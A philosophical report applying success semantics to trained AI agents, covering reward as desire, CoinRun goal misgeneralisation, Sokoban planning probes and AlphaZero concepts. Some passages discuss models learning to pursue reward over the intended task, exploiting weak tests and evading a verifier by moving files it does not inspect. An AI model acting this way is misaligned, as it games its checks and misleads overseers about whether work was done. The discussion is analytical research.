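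Every success depends partly on the absence of obstacles. A bird that catches an insect succeeds partly because of where the insect is and partly because of the state of the air. If every action the bird bases on its representation of the insect needs similar air, Blackburn's account does not explain why the representation is about the insect and not the air. Blackburn could say that the air is only a background condition. González de Prado Salas replies that what counts as background depends on what the person giving the explanation wants to know, and that an expert on flight might mention the air and leave out the insect's exact path. He does not claim to have refuted Blackburn, and his argument leaves room for a better account of explanation. He also suspects that Millikan's theory has a similar problem, because the conditions that helped an animal's ancestors succeed included the absence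 of many obstacles.

### Success by luck

González de Prado Salas mentions but sets aside the opposite problem, that a false belief can lead to success. A man believes that the London train leaves at five, but it leaves at four. His watch is an hour fast, so he arrives at four and catches it. Whyte, like Dokic and Engel, replies that *all* the actions a belief could lead to will succeed only if the belief is true. If the man tells a friend with an accurate watch to join him at five, the friend will miss the train. The equations also handle this case, because they concern what would happen if his belief about his watch were true. With an accurate watch, he would have arrived at five and missed the train.

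Luck that does not come from a second false belief is harder to handle. For example, a raincoat keeps the woman dry when her umbrella isn't in the car. We can exclude this case by counting only situations in which she would succeed whatever she wanted, but in those situations no obstacle blocks any of her actions. As we consider more desires, the truth condition excludes more obstacles.

The reply about boiling water used the opposite reasoning. It dropped the absence of salt from the content of the cook's belief because the cook could succeed whether or not the water contained salt. By the same rule, the umbrella should drop out of the content of the woman's belief, because she can stay dry without it. When an action succeeds without some condition, comparing successes is not enough to tell whether the condition was irrelevant to the belief or the agent was lucky. Blackburn's appeal to explanation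 is meant to distinguish these cases, since the umbrella does not explain why she stayed dry in the raincoat. Success semantics therefore depends more on explanation than Whyte's principle suggests.

### Degrees of belief

Weng Hong Tang's *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) describes a woman, Ida, who gives a proposition p an even chance of being true. Someone offers her a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs nothing if p is true. She wants money, so she accepts, and her action succeeds if p is false. If the content of her belief were whatever made this action succeed, she would have a partial belief that p is false, but she actually has a partial belief that p is true.

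The strength of a belief can even reverse the condition for success. In *Intentionality and Partial Belief*, Tang imagines a creature that must go left or right for food, where any food on the left is better. Suppose there is food on only one side, and it is worth three times as much if it is on the left. If the creature is 70% confident that the food is on the right, the expected value of going right is 0.7 and that of going left is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. So it goes left, and eats only if the food is on the side it thinks less likely. If it is 80% confident, the values are 0.8 and 0.6, so it goes right and eats only if the food is there, even though the content of its belief is the same.

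Whyte and Papineau, like Dokic and Engel, answer that we should look at what the person would do if she held the belief fully. Tang rejects this for two reasons. First, he argues that a state of 70% confidence could not have been a state of certainty, because it would then have been a different state. Second, we have to know which full belief to consider. Presumably it is the one with the same content as the partial belief, but that content is what Whyte was supposed to explain.

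Tang's second reason is the stronger, but it does not apply to every kind of mind. If one feature of a mental state carried its content and another carried its strength, we could identify the state without mentioning its content and ask what it would lead to at full strength. The first reason would then lose its force too, because the feature that carries the content could occur at either strength. Whether people or machines have minds like that is an empirical question, but if they don't, Whyte's answer assumes what it should explain.

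The philosopher David Lewis proposed another way to give partial beliefs content, by assigning an agent degrees of belief and desire together so that its choices maximise expected utility. Tang points out that if this works for partial beliefs, it also works for full beliefs. He uses the point against causal and functional theories of content, but it threatens success semantics equally, because a theory that covered both kinds of belief would make success semantics unnecessary.

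### Closed test environments

Of these objections, the one about obstacles is the most damaging to success semantics as an account of human and animal beliefs. It relies on the list of obstacles being endless, but in some test environments the list is finite. The following analysis is original and does not summarize any published view.

Suppose a developer trains a model to handle files on a simulated computer. The developer chose how this computer works, so the set of possible situations is definite. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 situations, and thirty give more than a billion, which is still finite. Nobody has to check them all, because success semantics requires only that there is a fact about what would happen in each.

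Suppose the model has an internal state that leads it to look for an invoice in folder A. Its task is sometimes to read the invoice and sometimes to delete it. In some runs, the developer locks the folder to prevent reading, deleting, or both. If the invoice is in folder A, the results are as follows.

| Locked against reading? | Locked against deleting? | Reading the invoice | Deleting the invoice |
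|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No | Yes | Succeeds | Fails |
| Yes | No | Fails | Succeeds |
| Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails |

If the invoice is anywhere else, both actions fail. At least one of the actions would succeed if and only if the invoice is in folder A and the folder isn't locked both ways. The double lock plays the same role as the wizard, since it blocks everything the model might do because of this state.

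Here, however, the developer can get rid of the wizard, either by never using both locks together or by adding a task that neither lock affects, such as stating which folder the invoice is in. The condition is then simply that the invoice is in folder A. The environment contains no other obstacles, and luck cannot interfere as long as the developer has not left a spare copy of the invoice where the model might read it by accident. Brandom's objection therefore fails within these limits.

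How closed the environment is depends partly on how the developer scores runs. A power cut can stop the machine that runs the simulation. Power cuts belong on the list of obstacles if the developer scores interrupted runs as failures, but not if the developer discards those runs, because then power cuts never produce failures.

Now suppose the same model, with the same internal state, works on a company's file server. Someone may have disconnected the drive that holds Folder A, or a colleague may move the invoice while the model is opening it. Again, the list of possible obstacles has no end. Whyte's principle faces this problem even during the tests, because it concerns what the model's actions would achieve in any circumstances and gives no reason to consider only those of the tests.

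A functional theory does give a reason, because training selected the state in the tests. It can treat the test environment as the normal conditions that the earlier repair could not define. The state might then still represent the invoice as being in folder A when the model works on the server, and the model would fail because the drive was disconnected, even though its belief was true.

But if the drive was connected in every test, the invoice was in folder A in exactly the same runs as it was in folder A *on a connected drive*, so the model's successes fit both contents equally well. On the server, with the drive disconnected, the state would be true if it had the first content and false if it had the second. The developer could separate the two by disconnecting the drive in some tests and including a task that the model could complete without it. Other features of the environment would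 still be the same in every run, and we could not tell from the model's successes whether the state's content included them.

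## Can a training reward do the work of a desire?

The file-handling model succeeded when it read or deleted the invoice, but only because its developer had decided to count those outcomes as success. Success semantics instead defines success as the fulfilment of the agent's own desire, so the model's beliefs get truth conditions only if something does for the model what a desire does for a person. It must help cause the model's action, and it must have a satisfaction condition that we can state without first knowing what the model believes.

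### The circle

The requirement about satisfaction conditions is hard to meet even for people. Success semantics explains what beliefs are about in terms of what would fulfil desires, and the matching principle explains what would fulfil desires in terms of what would happen if beliefs were true. Papineau compared this circle to a single equation with two unknowns.

Shojaeenejad reports that Dokic and Engel accept the circle and think it is harmless as long as we have independent evidence of what someone believes or wants. He objects that this turns a theory of what gives states their contents into advice on how to find out what those contents are. The objection matters for language models because interpreting a model as wanting to delete an invoice can be useful even if nothing about the model makes the interpretation correct.

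We could also try to define beliefs and desires together, by their roles. Two kinds of state together cause behaviour, and if the states of one kind have a property T, that behaviour gives the states of the other kind a property F. But Shojaeenejad points out that this description isn't detailed enough for us to conclude that T is truth and F is fulfilment, or even to identify which states are the beliefs. We need some desires whose contents are determined independently of these roles.

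### Whyte's solution and its weaknesses

Bertrand Russell suggested that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Eating ends a desire for food, but so can a glass of sour milk. In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), Whyte added a second condition, that the outcome must also reinforce the behaviour that led to it. Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge, eats some and stops wanting it, and is then more likely to go to the fridge the next time. Sour milk fails this condition because drinking it doesn't make a hungry person more likely to look for it the next time she is hungry.

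This covers only what Whyte called basic desires. A desire to be cremated can't work this way, since the person is no longer there to learn from the outcome. Whyte therefore proposed that basic desires give truth conditions to the beliefs that combine with them, and that those beliefs then give satisfaction conditions to the remaining desires.

*Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* argues that Whyte can't start with basic desires and work out the other contents step by step. A belief's truth condition is supposed to guarantee the fulfilment of *any* desire that the belief might combine with. If the belief also combines with a non-basic desire, we need that desire's satisfaction condition before we can work out the belief's truth condition. If it combines only with basic desires, we can't use it to work out the satisfaction conditions of non-basic ones. The argument defeats Whyte's step-by-step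 plan, but not Papineau's plan of solving for all the contents at once. Basic desires would then be known values in the equations and would rule out many solutions, though perhaps more than one would remain.

Even with basic desires, an outcome can reinforce an action without satisfying the desire behind it. Shojaeenejad discusses Whyte's example of someone who wants cherries and can't tell them from good imitations. Eating an imitation makes her desire go away and reinforces what she did, yet she wanted real cherries. She can also get what she wanted without any reinforcement. If someone forces cherries into her mouth and makes her swallow them, she has eaten cherries but done nothing that the outcome could reinforce.

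Whyte replied that a basic desire is for whatever would satisfy and reinforce in normal conditions, meaning conditions in which the outcome would keep its effect however much the person's perception improved. With a better palate, she would reject the imitations. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without knowing what the person wants. Shojaeenejad thinks "improvement" might just mean being able to tell more things apart, but he objects that the ability to distinguish microscopic events has nothing to do with wanting cherries, and that a finer palate might change what she wants instead of revealing it. He adds that better perception doesn't solve the problem of the forced cherries.

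His own solution starts with desires for sensations, such as a cherry-like taste. An imitation fulfils that desire, so there is no mistake to explain, and he can then build up to desires for things in the world in stages. It is unclear what would correspond to a taste in a language model. If it is the reward, the model's simplest beliefs would be about what produces reward, and any belief about invoices or cities would have to come at a later stage.

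### Reinforcement in Dretske and Schroeder

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) uses reinforcement to explain beliefs as well as desires. Suppose a state in a rat's brain occurs when a light is on but has no effect on the rat's paws. Pressing a lever brings food only when the light is on. As the rat learns this, the state comes to cause the pressing because it indicates that the light is on, a process Dretske calls recruitment. The state now has the function of indicating that the light is on, so it can misrepresent, for example if a fault in the eye produces it in the dark. The rat's desire is a different state, and it is a desire for food because it makes food reinforcing.

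Shojaeenejad points out that Dretske appeals to reinforcement that actually happened, whereas Whyte appeals to what *would* reinforce behaviour, even if it never does. Whyte's version has the advantage that a desire need not have a history of reinforcement.

For language models, though, only Dretske's version gives a definite answer. What would reinforce a person's behaviour depends on her own nervous system. A deployed model with fixed weights has nothing comparable, because no outcome would change the weights. What would reinforce its behaviour if training resumed depends on the verifier, since a developer could train the same weights by rewarding either correct answers or wrong ones. Dretske's version relies instead on what training did reinforce, which is already settled. It has the same drawback as all historical theories, since an accidental duplicate of the network would have no desires.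 It would also give only indirect grounds for attributing desires to a model that learned by imitating rewarded specialists, as DeepSeek-V4 did.

Nor can we read the satisfaction condition off the reinforcement alone. Suppose a verifier scores programs by the fraction of tests they pass. One of eight programs passes three tests out of ten, and the others pass none. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the score cancels out:

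advantage = (0.3 − 0.0375) / 0.0992 = 2.65

If the other seven programs failed completely, a program that failed most of its tests would get exactly the same advantage as a perfect one. Training would strongly reinforce it, so being reinforced can't be the same as succeeding. A theory that uses reward has to define success as what the verifier counts as full marks.

Timothy Schroeder ties desire to reward even more directly. *Desire's Own Reasons* summarises the view he shares with Nomy Arpaly, that to desire something is for one's reward system to constitute it as a reward. Roughly, when the person represents the thing as obtained, that representation contributes to the signal they learn from. On this view, learning is the core of desire, and action and pleasure are its usual effects.

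Schroeder's theory can't break the circle alone, because it assumes that the person can already represent the thing she wants. It explains which contents are desired, but not how any state comes to have content. It also fits language models awkwardly, because the verifier is a separate program from the model, whereas a person's reward system is part of her brain. We could treat the model, the verifier and the training program as a single system that has desires, but that system no longer exists once training ends.

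### Three candidates

Suppose a developer trains the file-handling model with a verifier that checks whether the invoice is on the disk after each run. Later, a user tells the model to delete an invoice. Three things might serve as the model's desire.

| Candidate | When it exists | Does it cause the action? | The action succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome the verifier rewards | During training | It affects later actions, but not the one being scored | The verifier finds no invoice on the disk |
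| A goal the policy has learned | From some point in training onwards | Yes, if there is such a goal | The model brings about whatever it learned to pursue |
| The instruction in the prompt | While the instruction is in the model's context | Yes, through the internal state it produces | The model deletes the invoice the user meant |

In most runs, all three conditions hold or fail together. But if, for example, the model moves the invoice to a disk that the verifier doesn't inspect, some hold and others fail. The problem of faulty checks arises in such cases.

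### Does a model want its reward?

The rewarded outcome has a great advantage because somebody has written its condition in a program, so we can find out what earns a reward of 1 without a theory of the model's beliefs. But a desire moves someone to act before she gets what she wants, whereas the verifier runs after the model has finished, so the reward can't have helped to produce the response that earned it.

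Deployment makes it even harder to treat the reward as a desire. The user's computer runs no verifier, but the model still looks for the invoice. If the reward were the desire, the model would have had desires during training and none after deployment. A defender could say that the deployed model's action succeeds if it *would* have earned a reward. That supplies a success condition, but nothing in the deployed model selects this verifier over any other, so the condition still depends on the developer's decision.

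According to a stronger argument, well known in AI safety, trained systems do not generally want reward. When a model solves a sum and the verifier returns 1, the update strengthens the steps that led to the answer. Those steps dealt with the sum, so the update need not add any interest in reward. Training does select models that get high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as solving the sum, so this selection doesn't show that the models want reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about evolution, which optimised for genetic fitness and produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

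This argument refutes the idea that a system trained on reward must want reward by definition, but it doesn't rule out that some systems will come to want it. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so it may already represent rewards and graders, and later training could strengthen steps that use those representations. If reward and the intended task sometimes diverge in training, a policy that predicts what will score well and acts on that prediction will get more reward than one that simply does the task.

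What a particular model pursues is therefore an empirical question, and common kinds of evidence don't settle it. A model that exploits a weak test may be repeating a trick that used to work, without pursuing a high score. A model that writes "this should get a higher reward" may mean only that the answer is better. A more informative experiment would give the model a choice, across many kinds of task, between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task for no reward. If it reliably chose the reward, it would have a goal that persists after training and guides what it does. That learned goal would be its desire, and the verifier's signal would only have helped to produce it.

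### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the classic demonstration that a learned goal can differ from the rewarded outcome. They trained a small neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else was rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent couldn't memorise a route.

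The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels, but its goal was not the one they had rewarded.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report figures from a rerun of the original experiment. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. The small gap supports the original finding, though their scoring differs from that of the original experiment and they were promoting their own commercial algorithm. They suggest that avoiding monsters and lava could account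 for the gap.

It is tempting to conclude that the agent wanted to reach the end and not the coin. Langosco and colleagues give a formula for inferences like this:

probability of a goal, given the behaviour ∝ probability of the behaviour, given the goal × prior probability of the goal

In training, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end of the level behave identically, so their behaviour there is not evidence for one goal over the other. Suppose that once the coin moves, a coin-seeker would miss it in 10% of levels and an end-seeker in 60% (invented figures). If the agent misses the coin in three levels in a row, the odds that it seeks the end rather than the coin rise by a factor of (0.6 / 0.1)³, or 216.

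But the 10% figure is right only if a coin-seeker knows where the coin is. The agent might want the coin and falsely believe that coins are always at the right-hand end. It would then miss the coin as often as an end-seeker, so the factor would be 1 and three misses would not favor either desire. We therefore need to know the agent's belief to infer its desire, so the same circularity arises in an actual experiment.

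The agent's behaviour at the end of the level gives some evidence about whether it wanted the coin. An agent that wanted the coin and had expected to find it there ought to turn back. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the coin is visible behind the trained agent, but the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall. This counts against a desire for the coin, but it isn't conclusive because, as Langosco and colleagues mention, an agent might not recognise the coin in an unfamiliar position.

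The jumping doesn't fit a desire to reach the end very well either. On Whyte's account, that desire should go away once the agent arrives, but the agent keeps jumping. Training had never required it to stop, because the level always ended at that point. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests and concluded that the agent had learned to move right, not to approach the wall. A tendency to move right is a poor substitute for a desire, since it is hard to say what would fulfil it.

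The CoinRun agent also complicates Schroeder's theory. One of its components chose moves and another estimated future reward, and they had learned different proxies for the coin. Only the component that estimated reward had learned to rely on location. If desires belong to whatever tracks reward, the agent's desire differed from the goal its movements suggested. GRPO does not use a component that estimates future reward, so a language model trained with it lacks even this rough counterpart of a reward system.

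In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line on the way. The rewards had not favoured colour over shape. On Dretske's theory, the agent's history fits a desire for yellow things, a desire for lines and a desire for yellow lines, and only its later choices suggest that colour mattered more.

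A developer can narrow the possibilities by varying the training. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues' algorithm instead examined levels without rewards and produced two hypotheses about the goal, one matching the coin and one matching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them. After further practice with the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The earlier rewards fitted both hypotheses, so deciding between them required new information.

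These agents learned from pixels and began with no knowledge. A language model starts reward training with representations of coins, walls and much else, so what it learns to pursue may generalise quite differently. The CoinRun experiments show that a learned goal can differ from the rewarded outcome, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Following an instruction

An instruction avoids several of these problems. It is present when the model acts, in deployment as well as in training. It also affects what the model does, since replacing "delete" with "read" changes the model's action. Instructions vary widely, so they can supply the variety of desires that success semantics requires to determine a belief's truth condition.

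But an instruction is text, and a person can read an order without wanting to carry it out. Likewise, a model summarising an email that contains the sentence "Delete all invoices" should report the sentence without deleting any invoices. So the best candidate for the desire is the internal state that leads the model to carry out an instruction, rather than the instruction itself.

That state needs a satisfaction condition. We can't just say it inherits one from the user's words, which mean that the invoice is to be deleted, because that assumes the model understands the words. We are trying to explain whether training gives the model's states any such content. English speakers give the sentence its meaning, but it doesn't follow that a state inside the model shares it.

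Reward can help here by playing a role closer to that of reinforcement in Dretske's theory. The following proposal is original to this report. A verifier usually scores an outcome in relation to the prompt. For example, a run prompted with "delete the invoice" earns a reward if the invoice is gone, while a run prompted with "read the invoice" earns one if the model reports the right total. Over many runs, training strengthens the link between the state that each instruction produces and actions that lead to the matching outcome. We can then say that the state causes the action and that the history of reward determines the state's satisfaction condition, which is the outcome for which training reinforced actions when the model was in that state.

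On this proposal, the reward plays part of the role that desires were supposed to play, though it is not itself a desire. The proposal avoids the circularity because it doesn't start from the contents of the model's beliefs. It also applies after deployment, because the state still occurs when a user gives an instruction, and removing the verifier doesn't change the state's history.

The appeal to training history has two limits. The first is that most instructions users give never appeared in training, so the state's condition has to come from its parts, such as what "delete" and "invoice" each contribute. Papineau handled beliefs that nobody can act on in the same way, and it works only if the model combines those parts systematically. The second is that the yellow line problem remains. If deleting an invoice and removing it from the disk's index always earned the same reward, the history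 fits both outcomes. The model's choices in new situations may favour one of them, but then its present dispositions help fix the state's condition along with its history.

### Are the dispositions stable enough?

All this assumes that a language model has settled dispositions to act. Patrick Butlin offers some support for this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024). He argues that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that systems which also use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. A language model trained with GRPO doesn't clearly belong to the second group. The training method includes no search through possible futures, although the model may compare several plans in its written reasoning before it makes a tool call.

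Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They hold that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but they reach no verdict on the dispositions. In their view, the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They think the way models play games suggests that the outputs might be, but they don't find this evidence decisive.

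Their doubt applies to the state that an instruction produces. If a model deletes an invoice when told "delete the invoice" but summarizes it when told "please get rid of the invoice", there may be no single state with a single satisfaction condition. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the training that follows pretraining mainly in terms of ratings by people or other AI systems. Training on checked outcomes could make a model more consistent than training on ratings does, because the same check would apply to every wording of a task.

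Frequent success, like R1-Zero's on competition problems, isn't enough to show that a model has a goal, because a thermostat usually produces the right temperature too. It would be better evidence if the model found another route to the same outcome when its usual route was blocked. A developer could test this with the invoice by locking the folder, leaving the key elsewhere on the disk, and varying the wording of the instruction and the key's location.

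## How simple can an agent be and still have beliefs?

Success semantics doesn't mention language, so we can try using it to decide which animals and machines have beliefs, and what those beliefs are about. It's also easier to see what reward can do in systems without language than in language models. If a network learned a game purely by trial and reward, the content of its states can't have come from human text.

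### Animals

José Luis Bermúdez applied success semantics to creatures without language in *Thinking Without Words* (2003). *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations* (Foxall and Pinheiro, 2022) explains his version in terms of a belief's "utility condition", the condition that must hold for the belief to help satisfy the desires that go with it. If a hungry squirrel digs under an oak, the digging gets it food if there is a nut there, so on this account the squirrel believes that there is a nut under the oak.

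Ramsey equated his chicken's belief with its avoidance of caterpillars. Bermúdez objected that a set of actions can't combine with a desire to produce an action. He therefore described true beliefs as "functions from desires to actions", meaning that a true belief turns each desire into behaviour that satisfies it. The squirrel's belief about the nut might send it to the oak when it is hungry and keep it away when a rival is watching.

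Nanay reports that Bermúdez was less critical of success semantics for animals than for human beliefs. Nanay also applies a version of the theory to animals, but to states he says are not beliefs. His main evidence is a demonstration with distorting goggles, in which people relearn a throw while their beliefs about the basket stay the same. A belief has to respond to the other beliefs it rests on, so if the state guiding the throw were a belief, it would have stayed the same too.

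Nanay adds evidence from visual illusions. A poker chip surrounded by smaller chips looks larger than it is, yet people who reach for it open their fingers to nearly the right width. He acknowledges that researchers dispute some of these experiments, and Foxall and Pinheiro point out that many of them are more than twenty years old.

Nanay argues that an animal that flees a predator or chases prey must have action-guiding states like these, even if it can't have beliefs. The goggles example shows at most that people have such states in addition to beliefs, so it doesn't settle which kind of state the squirrel has. To settle that, we would need to know whether the squirrel's state works together with its other states and desires or only guides its movements.

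### The thermostat

In a thermostat with a fixed setting, a metal strip bends as the room cools and eventually switches on the heating. Turning the heating on is useful if and only if the room is colder than the setting. By the standard Ramsey applied to the chicken, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold. Most of us would say that it believes nothing. If that is right, the standard is too permissive. Four further requirements might exclude the thermostat.

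| Requirement | Does the thermostat meet it? |
|---|---|
| The state can occur when its condition does not hold | Yes: ice held against the strip can bend it in a warm room |
| An identifiable inner state causes the action | Yes: the strip's bend closes the switch |
| The state can guide different actions and work with other states | No: it only switches the heating |
| The state combines with different desires | No: the setting never changes |

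A belief must be capable of being wrong, but even a very simple device can meet that requirement. Requiring inner states that cause actions doesn't exclude simple devices either, but it helps exclude systems whose behaviour we could describe in terms of beliefs although nothing inside them corresponds to the description. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) observe in *General agents contain world models* that it may be possible to fit beliefs and desires even to a policy that chooses every action at random.

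Some philosophers don't require an inner state. According to interpretationism, as *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) describes it, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and makes them easy to work out. An apple's "desire" to fall explains nothing, since we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures can have beliefs on this view. But interpretationists need not say that the thermostat has any, because an explanation that mentions only the strip is just as easy to use and also predicts what happens when someone holds ice against the strip.

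We can use interpretationism to decide when it is reasonable to talk about beliefs, but to apply success semantics we need something to assign a truth condition to. If no single state contributes to several of a system's actions, there is nothing whose effects we can compare.

### Separating the belief from the desire

A belief must combine with different desires. To see why, imagine an agent at the centre of a three-by-three grid, with a block in one of the four corners. The agent glimpses the block before the lights go out and can then move one square. The glimpse leaves the agent in an inner state, S, and it moves left.

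Suppose the agent has the same goal every time. If it moves left, someone who sees only its moves could say either that it wants to reach the block's column and believes the block is on the left, or that it wants to reach the column farthest from the block and believes the block is on the right. In both cases, the move succeeds if the belief is true. Only the belief and desire together have a success condition. Even if we knew the goal, S might just be a command to go left that represents nothing about the block.

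Now suppose that a signal gives the agent one of three goals after the lights go out. S stays the same, but the agent's move depends on the signal.

| Goal | Move in state S | Corners in which the block must be for the move to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the block's column | Left | Top left or bottom left |
| Reach the column farthest from the block | Right | Top left or bottom left |
| Reach the block's row | Up | Top left or top right |

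The top left is the only corner that makes all three moves succeed, so S represents the block as being there. If the agent had just one of these goals, the condition for success would cover two corners. S can't be a command to go left, because the agent goes right when it has the second goal. Nor can S mean that whatever the agent wants is on the left.

This result depends on already knowing what the signals mean. If we swap the meanings of the first two signals, and say that S represents the block as being in the *top right*, we predict the same moves. This is Papineau's problem of swapped contents on a small scale. More moves of the same kind wouldn't solve it, but the training history can. If a developer rewarded the agent after the first signal only when it ended up in the block's column, then on the proposal in the previous section, reaching the block's column is the satisfaction condition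 of the state that signal produces, which rules out the swap.

A thermostat with a fixed setting fails the requirement of varied desires, but one with a dial comes close to meeting it. Suppose the thermostat can both heat and cool the room, and its strip is bent as it normally is at 20°C. If someone sets the dial to 21°C, the thermostat heats the room, which is useful only if the room is colder than 21°C. If someone sets it to 19°C, the thermostat cools the room, which is useful only if the room is warmer than 19°C. The same bend leads to useful actions at both settings only if the room is between 19°C and 21°C, and intermediate settings would narrow the range further. By the reasoning used for S, the strip represents the room as being at about 20°C.

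We could accept that the strip has a very limited sort of belief, or we could also require that a belief be usable in flexible ways. The strip doesn't meet that requirement because it can't, for example, combine with a state that registers an open window to make the device wait until someone closes the window before heating. Flexible use and varied desires both come in degrees, so they don't sharply separate systems with beliefs from those without, but they do give us something definite to look for in a trained network.

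### A network that plans

Foxall and Pinheiro argue that psychologists can find out what an action-guiding state represents only through the beliefs that people put into words. If so, psychologists could not find out what an animal's states represent. With an artificial network, however, experimenters can read and change the internal states directly.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The network learned from reward over 250 million moves, without human text or a built-in model of the game.

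The experimenters trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a given piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the network's own movements. Both did far better than probes that were given only the board. A probe that used a single square's activations had just 160 parameters, so it probably wasn't working out the plan itself. Together the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network began with an obvious route and switched to a longer one when the first proved impossible. The plans also improved when the experimenters made the network wait five steps before moving.

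To test whether the plans guided the network's behaviour, the experimenters designed levels that had a short solution and a long one. They altered the network's activations to represent a plan that avoided the short route and started along the long one. An alteration counted as successful only if the network then solved the level the long way. In the last of the network's three layers, alterations succeeded 98.8% of the time for the network's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations of similar size. The effect was weaker in the first layer, where alterations to a box's route succeeded 56.2% of the time and random ones 31.5%.

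This is strong evidence of identifiable inner states that cause actions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports a consensus that networks of this design represent their future states and actions. But states that represent what the network will do resemble intentions more than beliefs. When the experimenters changed the planned route, the network followed the new one, which made the representation correct. If they had instead given it a false belief about where a wall was, it should have acted as though the wall were there and perhaps failed.

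A defender of success semantics could say that each plan includes a belief about means to ends, such as the belief that pushing a box along a certain route will get it to a target. That belief would be false if the route were blocked. But the network always has the same goal, so the state that is supposed to be the belief might equally be a command to push the box that way. A developer could test this by training a network that was sometimes rewarded for keeping boxes off the targets. If the same state led the network to push a box along the route when its goal was to get boxes onto targets, and to avoid the route when its goal was to keep them off, the state would not be just a command.

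### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its neural network learned to predict who would win and which moves its search procedure would favour. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for familiar chess concepts in this network, such as whether a player is in check or can capture the opponent's queen. The probes found little early in training, but for many concepts their accuracy rose quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

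These states are better candidates for beliefs than the Sokoban plans, because they concern the position on the board rather than the network's next moves. But McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation. A probe might detect that the queen is open to capture even if the network never used this information to choose a move. The Sokoban study did show that its states affect the network's moves, but those states are closer to plans than to beliefs.

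In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked. They searched for a direction in the network's activations that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero preferred from worse lines. They kept a concept only if it helped another AI system to learn and seemed to be missing from human games. In one example, most players would attack at once with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board.

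Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried positions that illustrated such concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried further positions. Their later choices agreed more often with AlphaZero's. This suggests that AlphaZero had discovered something useful that people could learn, although four players are a small sample. The result is weaker evidence about belief, because the grandmasters learned from moves and not from the network's activations, and their improvement doesn't show what role those activations play. A concept that favours slow regrouping may also be closer to a strategy than to a belief.

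AlphaZero always plays to win, so the same difficulty arises for its states as for the Sokoban network's. A state that occurs when the opponent's queen is open to capture could mean that the queen is open to capture or that capturing it is a good idea. We could distinguish these meanings in a program that sometimes played to lose, because capturing the queen would usually be a bad idea when the program was trying to lose.

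### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent has many goals and is good enough at pursuing them, its policy must contain a model of its environment. They use "model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. Others use the term differently, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

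Their proof uses the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability P, and the gate closes again after each pull. We ask the agent either to step left and then have the gate open at most k times in 100 pulls, or to step right and then have it open more than k times. If k is small, a competent agent steps right, since more than k openings are likely. If k is large, it steps left. If it switches when k is about 30, P must be about 0.3. We can work out the probability from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

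The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent always sees the whole situation and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

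√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. Agents that have to plan further ahead therefore need more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model, however many of these goals it has. The thermostat with a dial, for instance, doesn't need a model of how rooms warm up.

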